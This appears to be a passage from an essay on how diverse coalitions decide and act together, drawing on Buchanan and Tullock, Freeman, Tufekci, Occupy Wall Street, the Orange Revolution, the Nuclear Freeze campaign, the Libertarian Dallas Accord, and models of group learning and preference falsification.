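Treating partners' decisions as independent is a simplification, because partners talk to one another, copy those they trust, and often share interests. If all ten always decided the same way, they would all accept a proposal 90 per cent of the time, as often as any one of them. Organisers also revise a proposal after hearing objections. But other pressures make agreement less likely. A union may refuse because a rival has accepted, and some people take pride in objecting, a habit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticised in a 2009 essay. A partner may also hold out when it knows that nothing can happen without its consent.

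### Why diverse groups choose rules that block action

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered this kind of holding out in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book about how rational people would choose a constitution. They distinguished two costs of making decisions together. One is the time and effort of reaching agreement. The other is what they called an external cost, the harm a person expects from what others do, including group decisions he opposes.

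These costs move in opposite directions as the number of people who must agree rises. In their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that the external cost falls to zero under unanimity, because every member has a veto and can't be overruled. But the cost of reaching agreement climbs steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. If six partners out of ten are enough, the others can replace one who asks for too much. If all ten have to agree, nobody can be replaced, so each can gain by holding out. A rational member prefers the rule that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

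The best rule depends on how much the members differ. The table below gives invented costs for a typical member of two ten-partner coalitions, one whose partners want similar things and one whose partners don't.

| Partners who must agree | Similar partners: being overruled + deciding = total | Diverse partners: being overruled + deciding = total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 + 1 = 21 | 100 + 2 = 102 |
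| 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 60 + 10 = 70 |
| 9 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| 10 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 0 + 90 = 90 |

The similar partners do best with a simple majority. They have little to fear from one another's decisions, so none needs a veto. The diverse partners do best when nine have to agree, which is much harder, and even then the total loss is 60. If each would lose only 50 in influence by acting separately, they would rather not make joint decisions at all.

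Buchanan and Tullock drew the same conclusion about countries in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book. In a sharply divided community, near-unanimity requires too much bargaining to be practical, but members are too afraid of one another to accept anything less. Buchanan and Tullock advised such communities to decide fewer things collectively.

They were writing mainly about governments, whose citizens cannot easily leave. A church that dislikes a coalition's decision can quit immediately, so the decision can do it less harm, and it should be more willing to accept majority rule. But a coalition that keeps overruling its partners will lose them, along with the numbers that were its reason for being broad.

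### Leaders nobody chose

Some groups try to avoid the problem by having no formal rules or leaders. Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, criticised this practice from inside the American women's liberation movement. Many of the movement's groups had begun as meetings where women discussed their own lives, and informality suited this. They usually foundered when they tried to do something more specific without changing how they were organised.

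Freeman argued that a structureless group is impossible. People who spend time together soon develop habits about who listens to whom, and if the group has no formal way to make decisions, those habits determine who influences them. The most influential people tend to be friends who talk between meetings, and a woman with a full-time job may have no time to get to know them. Freeman did not accuse such friends of plotting, and she thought their influence could be useful. But the group has no means of removing their power because it never granted it.

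The same thing happened with the movement's public representatives. The movement had chosen no spokeswomen, so journalists who wanted to know its position picked women who had caught the public's attention. Other members resented these "stars" and attacked them. Some of the stars left the movement, and others stopped feeling responsible to it.

Freeman did think that an unstructured group could work well if it had a narrow task, a small and fairly uniform membership, constant communication, and skills that several members shared. She put the limit at about five people, or ten to fifteen if they formed overlapping subgroups. She wrote that people from very different backgrounds would keep misunderstanding each other. Members of the kind of group she describes hardly need a procedure because they already understand one another, but most broad coalitions don't meet her conditions.

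She wanted larger groups to delegate specific tasks to specific people, hold them accountable to the members who chose them, rotate the work, and share information widely. None of this requires members to share an ideology beyond the movement's general aim.

Freeman's evidence was her experience of one movement, and other participants drew different lessons from it. In *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), published in the journal *Black Rose*, Cathy Levine called Freeman's essay well meant but destructive and defended small leaderless groups. The two women were partly concerned with different purposes. Freeman's main complaint was that small groups couldn't run a national campaign, but they may still be a good place to develop ideas and friendships.

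### Crowds that cannot change tactics

The internet lets a very large group form before anyone has worked out how it will make decisions. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who spent years among protesters in several countries, called the result a "tactical freeze" in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). A crowd gathers around one slogan or tactic, often the only thing its members have agreed on. When circumstances change, the group has no accepted way to choose a new tactic, so it repeats the old one.

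She watched this happen in Istanbul in June 2013, when protesters occupied Gezi Park to prevent its demolition. In a survey by the polling firm KONDA, 93 per cent of participants said they had come as ordinary citizens rather than for an organisation. The government wanted to negotiate, but the protesters had no recognised leaders, so it chose whom to negotiate with. It first invited a group that included television actors with no connection to the protest. After the protesters ridiculed this, it invited activists and heads of organisations who had taken part.

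The government offered to hold a national vote on the park's future. Some of the crowd cheered and others booed. The next day the protesters split into discussion groups of hundreds of people each and talked for about nine hours. They didn't reach a decision because nobody had established who could take part or how the groups would decide. Some people began to take down their tents while others stayed. The police cleared the park a few hours after the prime minister told the protesters to leave.

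In Egypt two years earlier, the crowd in Cairo's Tahrir Square had agreed on one demand, the resignation of President Hosni Mubarak. When he resigned after eighteen days and a military council took over, many experienced activists feared a return to military rule. But the protesters had no way to discuss what to ask of the council or to negotiate with it. Most went home within days.

Leaderlessness did have advantages. Mubarak's government invited Wael Ghonim, the founder of an important Facebook protest page, to the presidential palace, probably to buy him off or frighten him. The government could gain nothing from this because Ghonim had no authority to make concessions. A movement is also harder to destroy through killings or arrests if it has no leaders.

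Tufekci compared these protests with the American civil rights movement, which was also broad and quarrelsome. Montgomery, Alabama, had 68 African American organisations when the bus boycott began there in 1955. They helped deliver a leaflet to almost every African American home within a day. Activists then organised a carpool of about 325 cars and kept the boycott going for a year despite bombings and legal attacks. Before the March on Washington in 1963, other leaders thought John Lewis's speech was too radical. After tense negotiations he agreed to change it, and the march went ahead without a public split.

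The comparison suggests that mixed beliefs alone did not cause the failures in Istanbul and Cairo. The civil rights organisers disagreed about aims and methods, but they had leaders whose decisions most participants would follow, and years of experience in bargaining with one another. They also shared a cause and faced violent opponents, which may have made compromise easier. Tufekci's cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a decision procedure. A group can also have a procedure without strong leaders. Waging Nonviolence's *Is it now too easy to organize mass protest?* (2018), a generally admiring review, said that her analysis would benefit from more attention to participatory decision-making. Occupy Wall Street, for example, was just as suspicious of leaders as the protesters in Istanbul and Cairo, but it did have a procedure.

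### How Occupy Wall Street made decisions

Occupy Wall Street protested against economic inequality from a camp in Zuccotti Park, near New York's financial district, in the autumn of 2011. Its organisers considered how the movement would make decisions before setting up the camp. One organiser recalled in *Enacting the Impossible (On Consensus Decision Making)* (Common Dreams, 2011) that about a dozen people met on 2 August as a self-appointed "process committee" to plan a general assembly for New York.

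The assembly used what participants called modified consensus. *occupy wall street comes the boston* (2011), an eyewitness account of a sister assembly that copied the rule, explains that any participant could block a proposal and 90 per cent of the assembly could override the block. Good facilitators tried to avoid that vote by asking the objector what was wrong and looking for a settlement. According to Crooks and Liars' *consense or not consense* (2013), most Occupy assemblies and working groups required either unanimity or 90 per cent support, so that every participant's concerns would be heard.

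Under this rule, eleven people in an assembly of a hundred could defeat a proposal that the other 89 supported. Buchanan and Tullock's theory helps explain why a crowd of strangers with very different political views would want that protection for minorities. Buchanan and Tullock also noted that people who enjoy political discussion will tolerate more of it, and so will choose rules that require wider agreement. Tufekci found that many protesters valued participation for its own sake, so some of the long meetings that outsiders saw as a drawback were part of what people had come for.

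The assembly could decide some practical matters. On 30 October, according to HuffPost's *The Revolution Will Not Have Demands (Yet)* (2011), it approved $4,000 for blank T-shirts, which the camp's screen printers would decorate and sell to raise money. The same evening it failed to reach consensus on buying a refurbished iPad for $299. The iPad may have been harder to agree on because the working group that requested it wanted it for experiments with voting, which raised the question of how the movement should be governed.

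Political questions were no easier to settle. The National Memo's *Occupy Wall Street Tables Resolution Denouncing Two-Party System* reported that the assembly put off a resolution to refuse support to both Democrats and Republicans. The outlet interpreted this as a wish to keep options open, which may be right, since members disagreed about elections and a vote would have driven some of them away. But the delay also left the occupation without a common policy on elections.

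### The dispute over demands

The longest argument was over whether to demand anything. In October about 25 protesters were meeting as a Demands Working Group. *protesters debate what demands if any* (2011), an article reposted by SBYNews, quotes one of them, a history teacher named Shawn Redden, as saying "we absolutely need demands" and citing Frederick Douglass's remark that power concedes nothing without a demand. On 30 October the group proposed "Jobs for ALL", a large programme of public works and services, to the assembly. The movement never adopted it as an official demand.

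Opponents of demands objected on principle. JJIE, a news site on juvenile justice, quoted the protester Gabriel Willow, who said that demands "are disempowering since they require someone else to respond". He added that the protesters could come up with some, but he didn't think people would vote for them. His remarks leave it unclear whether participants rejected demands on principle or wanted them but couldn't agree on which.

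The voting rule makes the two hard to tell apart. Adopting demands required support from nine-tenths of the assembly, so a minority of just over a tenth could block them without winning a vote.

Some participants thought the assembly's informal leaders were also to blame. An insider's account in The Charnel-House's *The Vision & Goals working group from #Occupy Wall Street* describes conflict between the Demands group and the "Facilitators", who in the writer's opinion effectively ran the assembly. He took part in the conflict, so his account is weak evidence of what the facilitators intended. But it fits Freeman's argument and suggests that a formal voting procedure is not enough if participants have no control over the people who run the meetings.

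The movement's defenders replied that it had refused demands deliberately, and its origins support this claim. According to an archived encyclopedia article, *Occupy Wall Street*, the anthropologist David Graeber and several associates went to an earlier group's assembly that summer, were disappointed to find it preparing a march with demands already decided, and formed their own assembly. A list of demands would also have given people who disliked any item on it a reason to stay away. A complaint about inequality and the power of banks could attract socialists, anarchists and disappointed Democrats.

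Without a common plan, a movement can change public debate more easily than law, because people can repeat a slogan separately. Defenders also credit Occupy with making inequality a national subject under the slogan "We are the 99 per cent", and by its fifth week the protest had imitators around the world. If they are right, influence does not always require both numbers and a common plan. Freeman had already distinguished between the two kinds of change in women's liberation, whose ideas spread widely while the work that needed coordinated political power went undone. Tufekci thought that the Gezi protests in Turkey had changed the national conversation too, yet the ruling party comfortably won two major elections within a year.

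After the police cleared Zuccotti Park in November 2011, the participants could not agree on what to do next. Even a spokescouncil, in which working groups would report back to the full assembly, had seemed too hierarchical to many of them. Most dispersed, and according to Tufekci many did not mobilise again until the 2016 presidential election, when they supported Senator Bernie Sanders. His campaign already had a programme and a way of making decisions. In 1972, Freeman had observed that women from unstructured groups who wanted to take part in national action similarly had to join campaigns that more formal organisations had planned.

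## How people who disagree on reasons can agree on an act

The coalition of 100 in the earlier example could have avoided contradicting itself by voting only on its plan, but the plan would still have lost. Leaving out the reasons helps only when people's different reasons lead them to the same act. They may then be able to act together without agreeing on why the act is right.

### Agreement without a common theory

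The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, meaning agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he tried to explain how people with different philosophies settle legal disputes. He argued that they try to agree on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, using no more theory than the case requires. If they disagree about a general principle, they move to something more particular.

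One judge may value free speech because it helps voters govern themselves, and another because people have a right to express themselves. Both can rule that a city may not ban a peaceful march, citing an earlier ruling about a similar march. Neither has to say the other's deepest convictions are wrong, and Sunstein thought such agreements were an important way for diverse people to show each other respect.

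Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* suggests that agreement on an act without agreement on the reasons also plays a large role outside law, including in democratic discussion. But courts are a more favourable setting for it than coalitions, because a court has few judges, has to decide the case before it, and already has a rule for deciding when the judges disagree. A coalition can put a question off indefinitely, and its partners can leave.

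Suppose a church, a shopworkers' union and an association of small shopkeepers all support a law that would close large stores on Sundays. The church wants people to be free to worship, the union wants its members to have a day of rest, and the shopkeepers want less competition. The table shows which groups would accept the law and each of three alternatives the government might offer.

| Proposal | Church | Union | Small shopkeepers |
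|---|---|---|---|
| Close large stores all day on Sundays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Close them only on Sunday mornings | Yes | No | No |
| Let them open, but guarantee workers a weekday off | No | Yes | No |
| Let them open, but tax their Sunday sales to help small shops | No | No | Yes |

The partners can campaign for the original law without discussing religion or competition. But each alternative would satisfy only one of them, so a government that wanted to split the coalition could choose which partner to satisfy.

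### Consensus, compromise and vague wording

The philosopher John Rawls described a more ambitious kind of agreement, the overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different religious and philosophical doctrines support the same basic principles of justice, each for moral reasons from their own doctrine. A Catholic may support religious freedom because he thinks God wants faith to be voluntary, and an atheist because she thinks people should run their own lives. Rawls wanted both to keep supporting religious freedom even if their own side became strong enough to do without it, whereas enemies observing a truce might break it once they were strong enough.

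Rawls and Sunstein both let people keep their different reasons. Rawls sought agreement on principles that could guide many later decisions, while Sunstein emphasised agreement on particular cases. The church and the union in the example may support the same Sunday law without sharing a view of justice.

In a compromise, each side gives up something it wanted. If the union had asked for two days of closure and the shopkeepers for one afternoon, they might have settled on closing on Sunday. An incompletely theorised agreement need not involve sacrifice, because the act may be exactly what each partner wanted. Many agreements combine the two, with some partners getting their first choice and others settling for less.

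A deliberately vague text lets people sign the same words without agreeing on what to do. The three partners could call for "a fair day of rest" without saying whether stores should close. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, treated agreement on abstract phrases such as "equality under the law" as another kind of incompletely theorised agreement, and thought it crucial to making constitutions. Countries with constitutions usually have courts to decide later what such phrases require, but a coalition has none, so its members must argue about the meaning themselves as soon as somebody drafts a bill.

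### When people share only a word

The AI researcher Andrew Critch used the term "conflationary alliance" for a group whose members use the same word in different senses and mistake this for agreement. People who sign a vague text, by contrast, often know that they disagree.

Critch (2023) developed the idea in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* after interviewing people about what they meant by "consciousness". He concluded that they meant different things and did not realise how much they differed. Most used the word for an experience they noticed in themselves and valued for its own sake. They could therefore all agree that consciousness was morally valuable, although one might mean the ability to feel pain and another the ability to reflect on their own thoughts.

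Critch acknowledged that his evidence was anecdotal. His questions may also have exaggerated people's disagreement, because he steered them away from near-synonyms such as "awareness" and "experience" and asked them to describe how the process worked. Two people who mean the same thing by "sleep" might give very different accounts of how it works. But an alliance of this kind can form around any word that people value and seldom define, so the idea doesn't depend on his being right about consciousness.

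Such an alliance can easily recruit and raise money, since everybody approves of its stated purpose, but it gets into trouble when it has to choose an act. If the three partners had campaigned to "protect Sunday", the government might have offered to close stores in the morning, and only then would the church have learned that the union did not consider this protection. Leaders may also avoid asking what "protect" means, because a clear definition would drive some supporters away. Partners could discover such disagreements earlier by asking one another which specific measures they would count as a success.

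### The Orange Revolution

Some coalitions agree only on what to stop. In *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution*, Beissinger (2013) called these negative coalitions, whose members have very different preferences on most major issues and are united mainly by their rejection of a particular outcome. The Sunday coalition could become one if its partners agreed only on defeating a bill to let stores open. Beissinger used surveys to test whether the crowds in Ukraine's 2004 Orange Revolution fitted this description.

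That November, officials falsified the result of a presidential election in favour of Viktor Yanukovych, the candidate of President Leonid Kuchma's government. Up to a million people gathered in Kyiv's main square, in temperatures as low as −12 °C, to demand that the authorities annul the result. The opposition around Yanukovych's rival, Viktor Yushchenko, presented the protest as a struggle for democracy, and many foreign observers accepted that description.

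Beissinger's main source was a survey of 1,801 adults in March 2005, which asked about the protests among hundreds of other subjects. He classed respondents as revolutionaries if they had protested and had voted for Yushchenko in the final round, and 18.6 per cent had done both. He checked this against a shorter survey of 2,044 adults from 10 to 14 December 2004, before the outcome was known. In that survey, 13.6 per cent had protested and intended to vote for Yushchenko.

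Only 34 per cent of the revolutionaries in the March survey thought Ukraine needed a multiparty system, while 38 per cent thought it didn't and the rest were unsure. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who had opposed the revolution or stayed out of it. Most also agreed that a few strong leaders could do more for the country than laws and discussion. In the December survey, which asked for the two main reasons people had protested, 40 per cent of revolutionaries chose defending the values of a just, democratic society.

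They were just as divided about policy. About half opposed allowing the sale of land, 46 per cent wanted closer relations mainly with the West, and 30 per cent favoured joining NATO. A statistical analysis sorted them into three groups of roughly equal size: nationalists who supported privatisation and NATO membership, nationalists who opposed privatisation, and socialists who opposed both privatisation and NATO and wanted closer ties with Russia.

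But all three groups despised Kuchma, giving him average ratings of 1.7, 1.8 and 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. The revolutionaries also shared a language and a national identity. Ukrainian was the native language of 92 per cent of them, compared with 31 per cent of the revolution's opponents. This identity probably helped bring them into the square, although it had no bearing on whether farmers should be free to sell their land.

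Some people may have falsely claimed after the victory that they had taken part. If the December figure of 13.6 per cent was right, about a quarter of the people counted as revolutionaries in the March survey had not taken part. Even if none of them had favoured a multiparty system, support for it among the real participants would still have been only about 47 per cent. Some respondents' answers may also have reflected distrust of existing parties, but support was only 42 per cent among revolutionaries who said they trusted a party.

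The coalition succeeded in the one thing it had agreed on. The Supreme Court invalidated the result, and Yushchenko won the new vote on 26 December with 52 per cent. The coalition then quickly broke up. Its leaders quarrelled, its supporters returned to their separate parties, and few of them mobilised to defend the revolution's ideals. A joint government formed after the 2007 election collapsed after a year, as Riabchuk recounted in *Pluralism by default*. Yanukovych won the presidency in 2010. Haran judged in *From Viktor to Viktor* that the revolution had produced neither effective government nor democratic checks and balances, and that Ukraine was sliding back towards "soft" authoritarianism.

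The surveys cannot show that the participants' disagreements caused all this. Personal rivalries and a new division of powers between president and parliament might have split a more united coalition too. Beissinger thought some of the instability was inherent in revolutions that assemble huge crowds within days, because organisers have no time to select or instruct participants. But he noted that several new democracies survived after communism fell even though the revolutionary coalitions behind them broke up, and he attributed this partly to incentives from abroad. A negative coalition can therefore achieve something that outlasts it if other people or institutions are ready to take over the work.

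### The Nuclear Freeze

The US nuclear freeze campaign also opposed something, the arms race, but it proposed a specific act in its place. Randall Forsberg, a young researcher on defence and disarmament, thought peace groups needed to unite behind achievable goals. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she suggested two in 1979, a halt to nuclear weapons and an end to military intervention abroad, but soon dropped the second. Several peace groups were already asking the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons on its own. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too.

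Randall Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in 1980, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A freeze would preserve the existing balance between them, so people who relied on nuclear deterrence could support it. It would also open the way to deep reductions or abolition, which pacifists wanted. For those who would have preferred the United States to stop first, the freeze was partly a compromise.

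To keep the campaign respectable, the organisers turned down offers of an office from East Coast peace groups and set up their headquarters in St Louis. All the major American religious bodies except the fundamentalist denominations endorsed the freeze, as did 25 national labour unions, the American Nurses Association and the U.S. Conference of Mayors. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people attended a rally in New York, then the largest political demonstration in the country's history. That autumn, freeze proposals were on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. Support averaged 72 per cent in polls in 1983.

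The campaign had much less success in Washington. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in the spring of 1983, but the Senate defeated a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election to Ronald Reagan, whose administration never negotiated a freeze. News coverage fell sharply after 1983 and the movement dwindled. In 1987 the campaign merged with the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy to form the organisation now called Peace Action.

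Wittner nevertheless considered the movement a success. From April 1982, shortly after senators introduced the freeze in Congress, Reagan repeatedly said in public that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He later sought disarmament talks and found a partner in the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who often met Western peace campaigners. Wittner argued that by the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons, so the campaign had achieved its objectives. This is hard to judge because the Soviet Union was collapsing in the same years and might have cut its arsenal anyway.

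In *Coalitions and Political Movements* (1997), the political scientists Thomas Rochon and David Meyer used the freeze to develop a theory of movements as coalitions, and examined its successes and failures in influencing legislation, treaties and public opinion. Meyer later gave a more cautious account of the freeze's achievements than Wittner's in *How to Save the World*. He called the change in Reagan's language a small but not insignificant gain that eventually led to more concrete ones. He also credited the movement with bringing back arms control talks, which helped Gorbachev continue his reforms. But he noted that as the movement declined, American military spending was still rising and NATO was placing new missiles in Europe.

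Meyer explains the decline by arguing that antinuclear movements form around demands simple enough for a placard and weaken when the government seems able to manage the problem. The demands then appear less urgent and a diverse coalition becomes harder to keep together, which can happen even if the government does not grant what the movement asked for. After large protests against nuclear tests, a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, and the number of tests then increased. People who had feared fallout got much of what they wanted, but those who had hoped to end the arms race did not. In the 1980s, talks with Moscow could similarly satisfy supporters who mainly wanted a less belligerent president.

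Wittner put more weight on the administration's resistance, which slowed the campaign. Both explanations could be true, since some supporters may have left because they thought the danger was passing and others because they thought they had lost.

The demand also left later choices open. A few weeks after passing its freeze resolution, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. Some members evidently saw no conflict between supporting a freeze that the two governments might negotiate one day and funding a new weapon in the meantime. Meyer observed that popular campaigns often falter when they have to work out the details of their main demand, and that a citizens' movement is poorly suited to supervising complicated negotiations.

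### The Dallas Accord

American libertarians avoided a much more basic question for about three decades: whether there should be a state at all. The Libertarian Party, founded in 1971, included both minarchists and anarchists. Minarchists want a state that does little more than run the police, courts and armed forces. The party's anarchists thought that private firms could do even these jobs, and that every state violates people's rights. The party's original Statement of Principles gave government the function of protecting individual rights, which an anarchist could hardly endorse.

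At the Libertarian Party's 1974 convention in Dallas, delegates changed its Statement of Principles to read "where governments exist, they must not violate the rights of any individual". A minarchist could take this as a limit on a necessary institution, and an anarchist as a standard that no real government could meet. The delegates' understanding was that the party would not say whether a state should exist, and this became known as the Dallas Accord.

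In the accord, the two sides agreed to stay silent on that question. On most practical matters, such as cutting taxes or repealing drug laws, they wanted the same next step. They would have disagreed about where to stop, but the party never came close to having to decide. Its best presidential result of the century was about one per cent of the vote, in 1980.

The accord did not settle how radical the party should sound in the meantime. The party's 1980 presidential candidate, Ed Clark, described libertarianism as "low-tax liberalism", which infuriated the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard. After a bitter contest for the next nomination, much of the losing faction left the party. Both quarrels were mainly about strategy, which the accord did not cover.

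Libertarians usually date the end of the accord to the 2006 convention in Portland, Oregon, 32 years after Dallas. Delegates who wanted a shorter platform with wider appeal removed most of its sections. In 2008 the party adopted a new platform stating that government exists to protect the rights of every individual. Many delegates had joined long after 1974 and had little reason to feel bound by an informal bargain. But the neutral sentence in the Statement of Principles survived because changing it requires the votes of seven-eighths of the delegates, so it did not depend on members remembering why their predecessors had agreed to it.

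### Preparing for the next decision

Agreement on an act can replace shared belief if the act is specific enough for everyone to recognise and serves each partner's reasons. Ukrainian protesters could all see whether the authorities had annulled the vote. A call for a better political system would have been harder to act on, because the nationalists and the socialists wanted different systems.

The groups may also agree on later steps towards the same act. If some large stores ignored the Sunday law, the church, the union and the shopkeepers could all support prosecuting them, because enforcement would serve each group's purpose. But if the government proposed replacing the law with a guaranteed weekday off, they would have no common answer, whereas a strict group might find one in its doctrine.

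Partners can reduce this weakness by deciding in advance which offers they would reject together, or who may negotiate for them. They can also keep applying one narrow test, as the Anti-Saloon League did when it judged American politicians only by their votes on alcohol. Partners in coalitions concerned about AI often fear different harms, so they will need some such arrangement when a government offers a law that deals with only one of those harms.

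## What strictness costs

A strict group's doctrine helps it answer new proposals but also keeps people out, so fewer members share the group's expenses. If the doctrine is wrong, the group may follow it longer than a looser group would, and members who object may have to leave.

### Fewer people to share the cost

A campaign group with more members spends less per member on its office and staff, but more of its members are unhappy with what it does. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) focuses on a similar tradeoff in studying what determines the number of countries. Large jurisdictions have benefits, but a large and varied population is difficult to govern.

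The model is simple enough to work through, and Radax (2009), in *The number and size of nations revisited*, restated it compactly. The world is a line from 0 to 1 with people living evenly along it. A person's position is both where he lives and what kind of government he prefers. Each country has one government, which costs *k* however many people it serves, and citizens share that cost equally. A citizen's well-being is

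*U* = *g*(1 − *al*) + *y* − *t*

where *g* is the benefit he would get from a government exactly to his taste, *l* is his distance from the actual one, *a* measures how much distance matters, *y* is his income and *t* is his tax.

If there are *N* countries of equal size, each contains 1/*N* of the population, so everyone pays *kN* in tax. With the government in the middle of each country, the average distance from it is 1/4*N*, and the average loss from distance is *ga*/4*N*. Adding countries raises the tax and reduces the loss from distance. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the efficient number of countries:

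*N*\* = √(*ga*/4*k*)

Suppose a movement has 1,000 supporters, spread evenly from the most cautious to the most radical. Each group needs an office costing $40,000 a year, which is $40 per supporter if they all share one, so *k* is 40. A supporter at one end would value a policy from the other end at $640 less than the one he prefers, so *ga* is 640. The formula then gives two groups.

| Number of groups | Office cost per supporter | Average loss from distance | Total |
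|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $160 | $200 |
| 2 | $80 | $80 | $160 |
| 3 | $120 | $53 | $173 |
| 4 | $160 | $40 | $200 |

Four strict groups, each admitting a quarter of the range of opinion, do no better than one group that admits everybody. Members of the four groups like their policies much more but pay four times as much for offices. If an office cost only $10,000, the best number of groups would rise to four, so smaller and more uniform groups do better when organising is cheaper.

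Differences among members cause problems when they concern things that everyone has to share, such as a country's laws or a campaign's demands. Other differences may be harmless or even helpful. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, pointed out that a society may be better off if some people like turkey sandwiches and others like chicken.

The comparison with voluntary movements fails in several ways. Countries can tax their citizens, whereas a supporter who dislikes every group can stay home and contribute nothing. In the model, each person has exactly one government, but a campaigner can belong to three groups at once. *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2000) explains that people in the model cannot move, so joining another country means shifting the border. Campaigners can change groups without taking their neighbours along,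 and a group may also change what its members believe.

A more serious difference is that a government's services go to its own citizens, while a new law on pollution benefits people outside the group that won it. Influence over legislators may also grow with membership. The model omits this, so it probably understates what a movement loses by dividing into small groups. But it also omits how shared belief makes it easier to delegate and supervise work.

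The formula also assumes that opinion is spread evenly. Radax tested other distributions numerically and found that the central conclusion about the number of countries depended heavily on the distribution. He called the behaviour under an even spread "the exception, not the rule". Opinion in a movement may well cluster around a few positions, and a strict group built around one of them would lose fewer people than the example implies.

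### Settling too early on the worse option

Van den Steen found that people who agree experiment less. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman helps explain how a group that stops experimenting can get stuck with the worse of two options. He begins with four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Each works on the treatment he or she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one.

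The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each test had a 40 per cent chance of doing so, so the chance of two such results was 16 per cent. If the treatment had been worse, each test would have had a 60 per cent chance of coming out against it. After the researchers share these results, their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better fall to about 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent. None of them now thinks it is worth pursuing, and further work on the old treatment cannot correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's test, she would still have put the chance at about 56 per cent and tried the new treatment again.

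Zollman then simulated larger groups, comparing a ring, where each researcher heard only from two neighbours, with a network where everybody heard from everybody. The ring took much longer to reach a conclusion but settled on the better treatment more often. He also tested every possible network of three to six researchers and found the same tradeoff between speed and reliability. A run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once in a well-connected network, while in a sparse one some researchers don't hear about it and go on testing.

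In their 2017 paper *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor doubted that this happens often. Zollman had given the familiar option a success rate of 50 per cent and the better one 50.1 per cent, so his researchers were trying to detect a tiny difference. The 2017 paper repeated the simulations with a wider range of values. For ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

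Larger groups also had less to gain from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better option 100 per cent of the time and the fully connected network 99.12 per cent, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected network took 20. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and a slight difference between the options.

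Political campaigns may often meet these conditions. A movement might try a national strike once in ten years, and its organisers can seldom tell whether the strike or something else changed the government's mind. This is only an analogy, and Rosenstock and colleagues warned that nobody has a good sense of which real communities resemble which models. They also thought there were better remedies than ignoring good data, such as higher standards of evidence or people stubborn enough to keep investigating an unpopular option.

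The need for a period of disagreement did hold up in all the models they discussed. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman showed that a group can keep its members working on different options either by limiting what they hear or by giving them extreme beliefs. If it does both, they never come to agree.

Stubborn members help only if they are stubborn about different things. A strict group tends to collect people who are stubborn about the same thing, and if its doctrine forbids an alliance, no member will test how the alliance would work. A movement of several strict groups with different doctrines is in a better position, since each group will stick with its own tactic long enough to test it. But somebody has to compare the results and be willing to change, which is difficult if each group regards the others as traitors.

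### When members hide their doubts

Zollman's researchers report their findings honestly, but members of a strict group may have good reasons not to. The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for hiding what one really wants under pressure from others. His *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. People who dislike their government keep quiet while the opposition looks weak, and their silence keeps it looking weak. A small event that makes the opposition appear slightly larger can then bring down a government that had seemed unshakeable.

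Suppose all ten members of a committee privately doubt its plan. One would speak against it if one colleague already had, another if two had, and so on up to a ninth, who would wait for nine. The tenth would normally never speak. Every meeting therefore ends in unanimous support, and the chair reasonably believes the plan is popular. Then the tenth member loses his temper and says the plan is hopeless. That is enough for the first member to join him, then the second, and by the end of the evening all ten have spoken against it.

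*Now out of Never* applied Kuran's theory, which was about governments, to the East European revolutions of 1989. According to the article, people who had hidden their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising. Leaders of a strict movement similarly need to know whether members think a tactic is failing, but penalizing members who say so removes the most direct way to find out. Secret ballots and private surveys would help, as long as members trust the people who run them.

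### The German Communists and the "social fascists"

The best-known case of a strict party following a disastrous doctrine is the Communist Party of Germany in the years before Hitler came to power. The party belonged to the Moscow-based Communist International, or Comintern, whose decisions bound its member parties. In 1928 the Comintern announced that capitalism was entering a new period of crisis and that Communists should treat Social Democrats as enemies. By 1929 it officially called them "social fascists", reasoning that they kept workers loyal to capitalism and so did the same job as the fascists by other means.

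German Communists could still try to win over ordinary Social Democrats, but they were not to ally with the party's leaders. In 1931 they even supported a referendum, backed by the Nazis and conservative nationalists, to dissolve the parliament of Prussia, where Social Democrats led the government. The Communist leadership had first opposed the referendum but changed its position under pressure from Moscow. The referendum failed despite their support.

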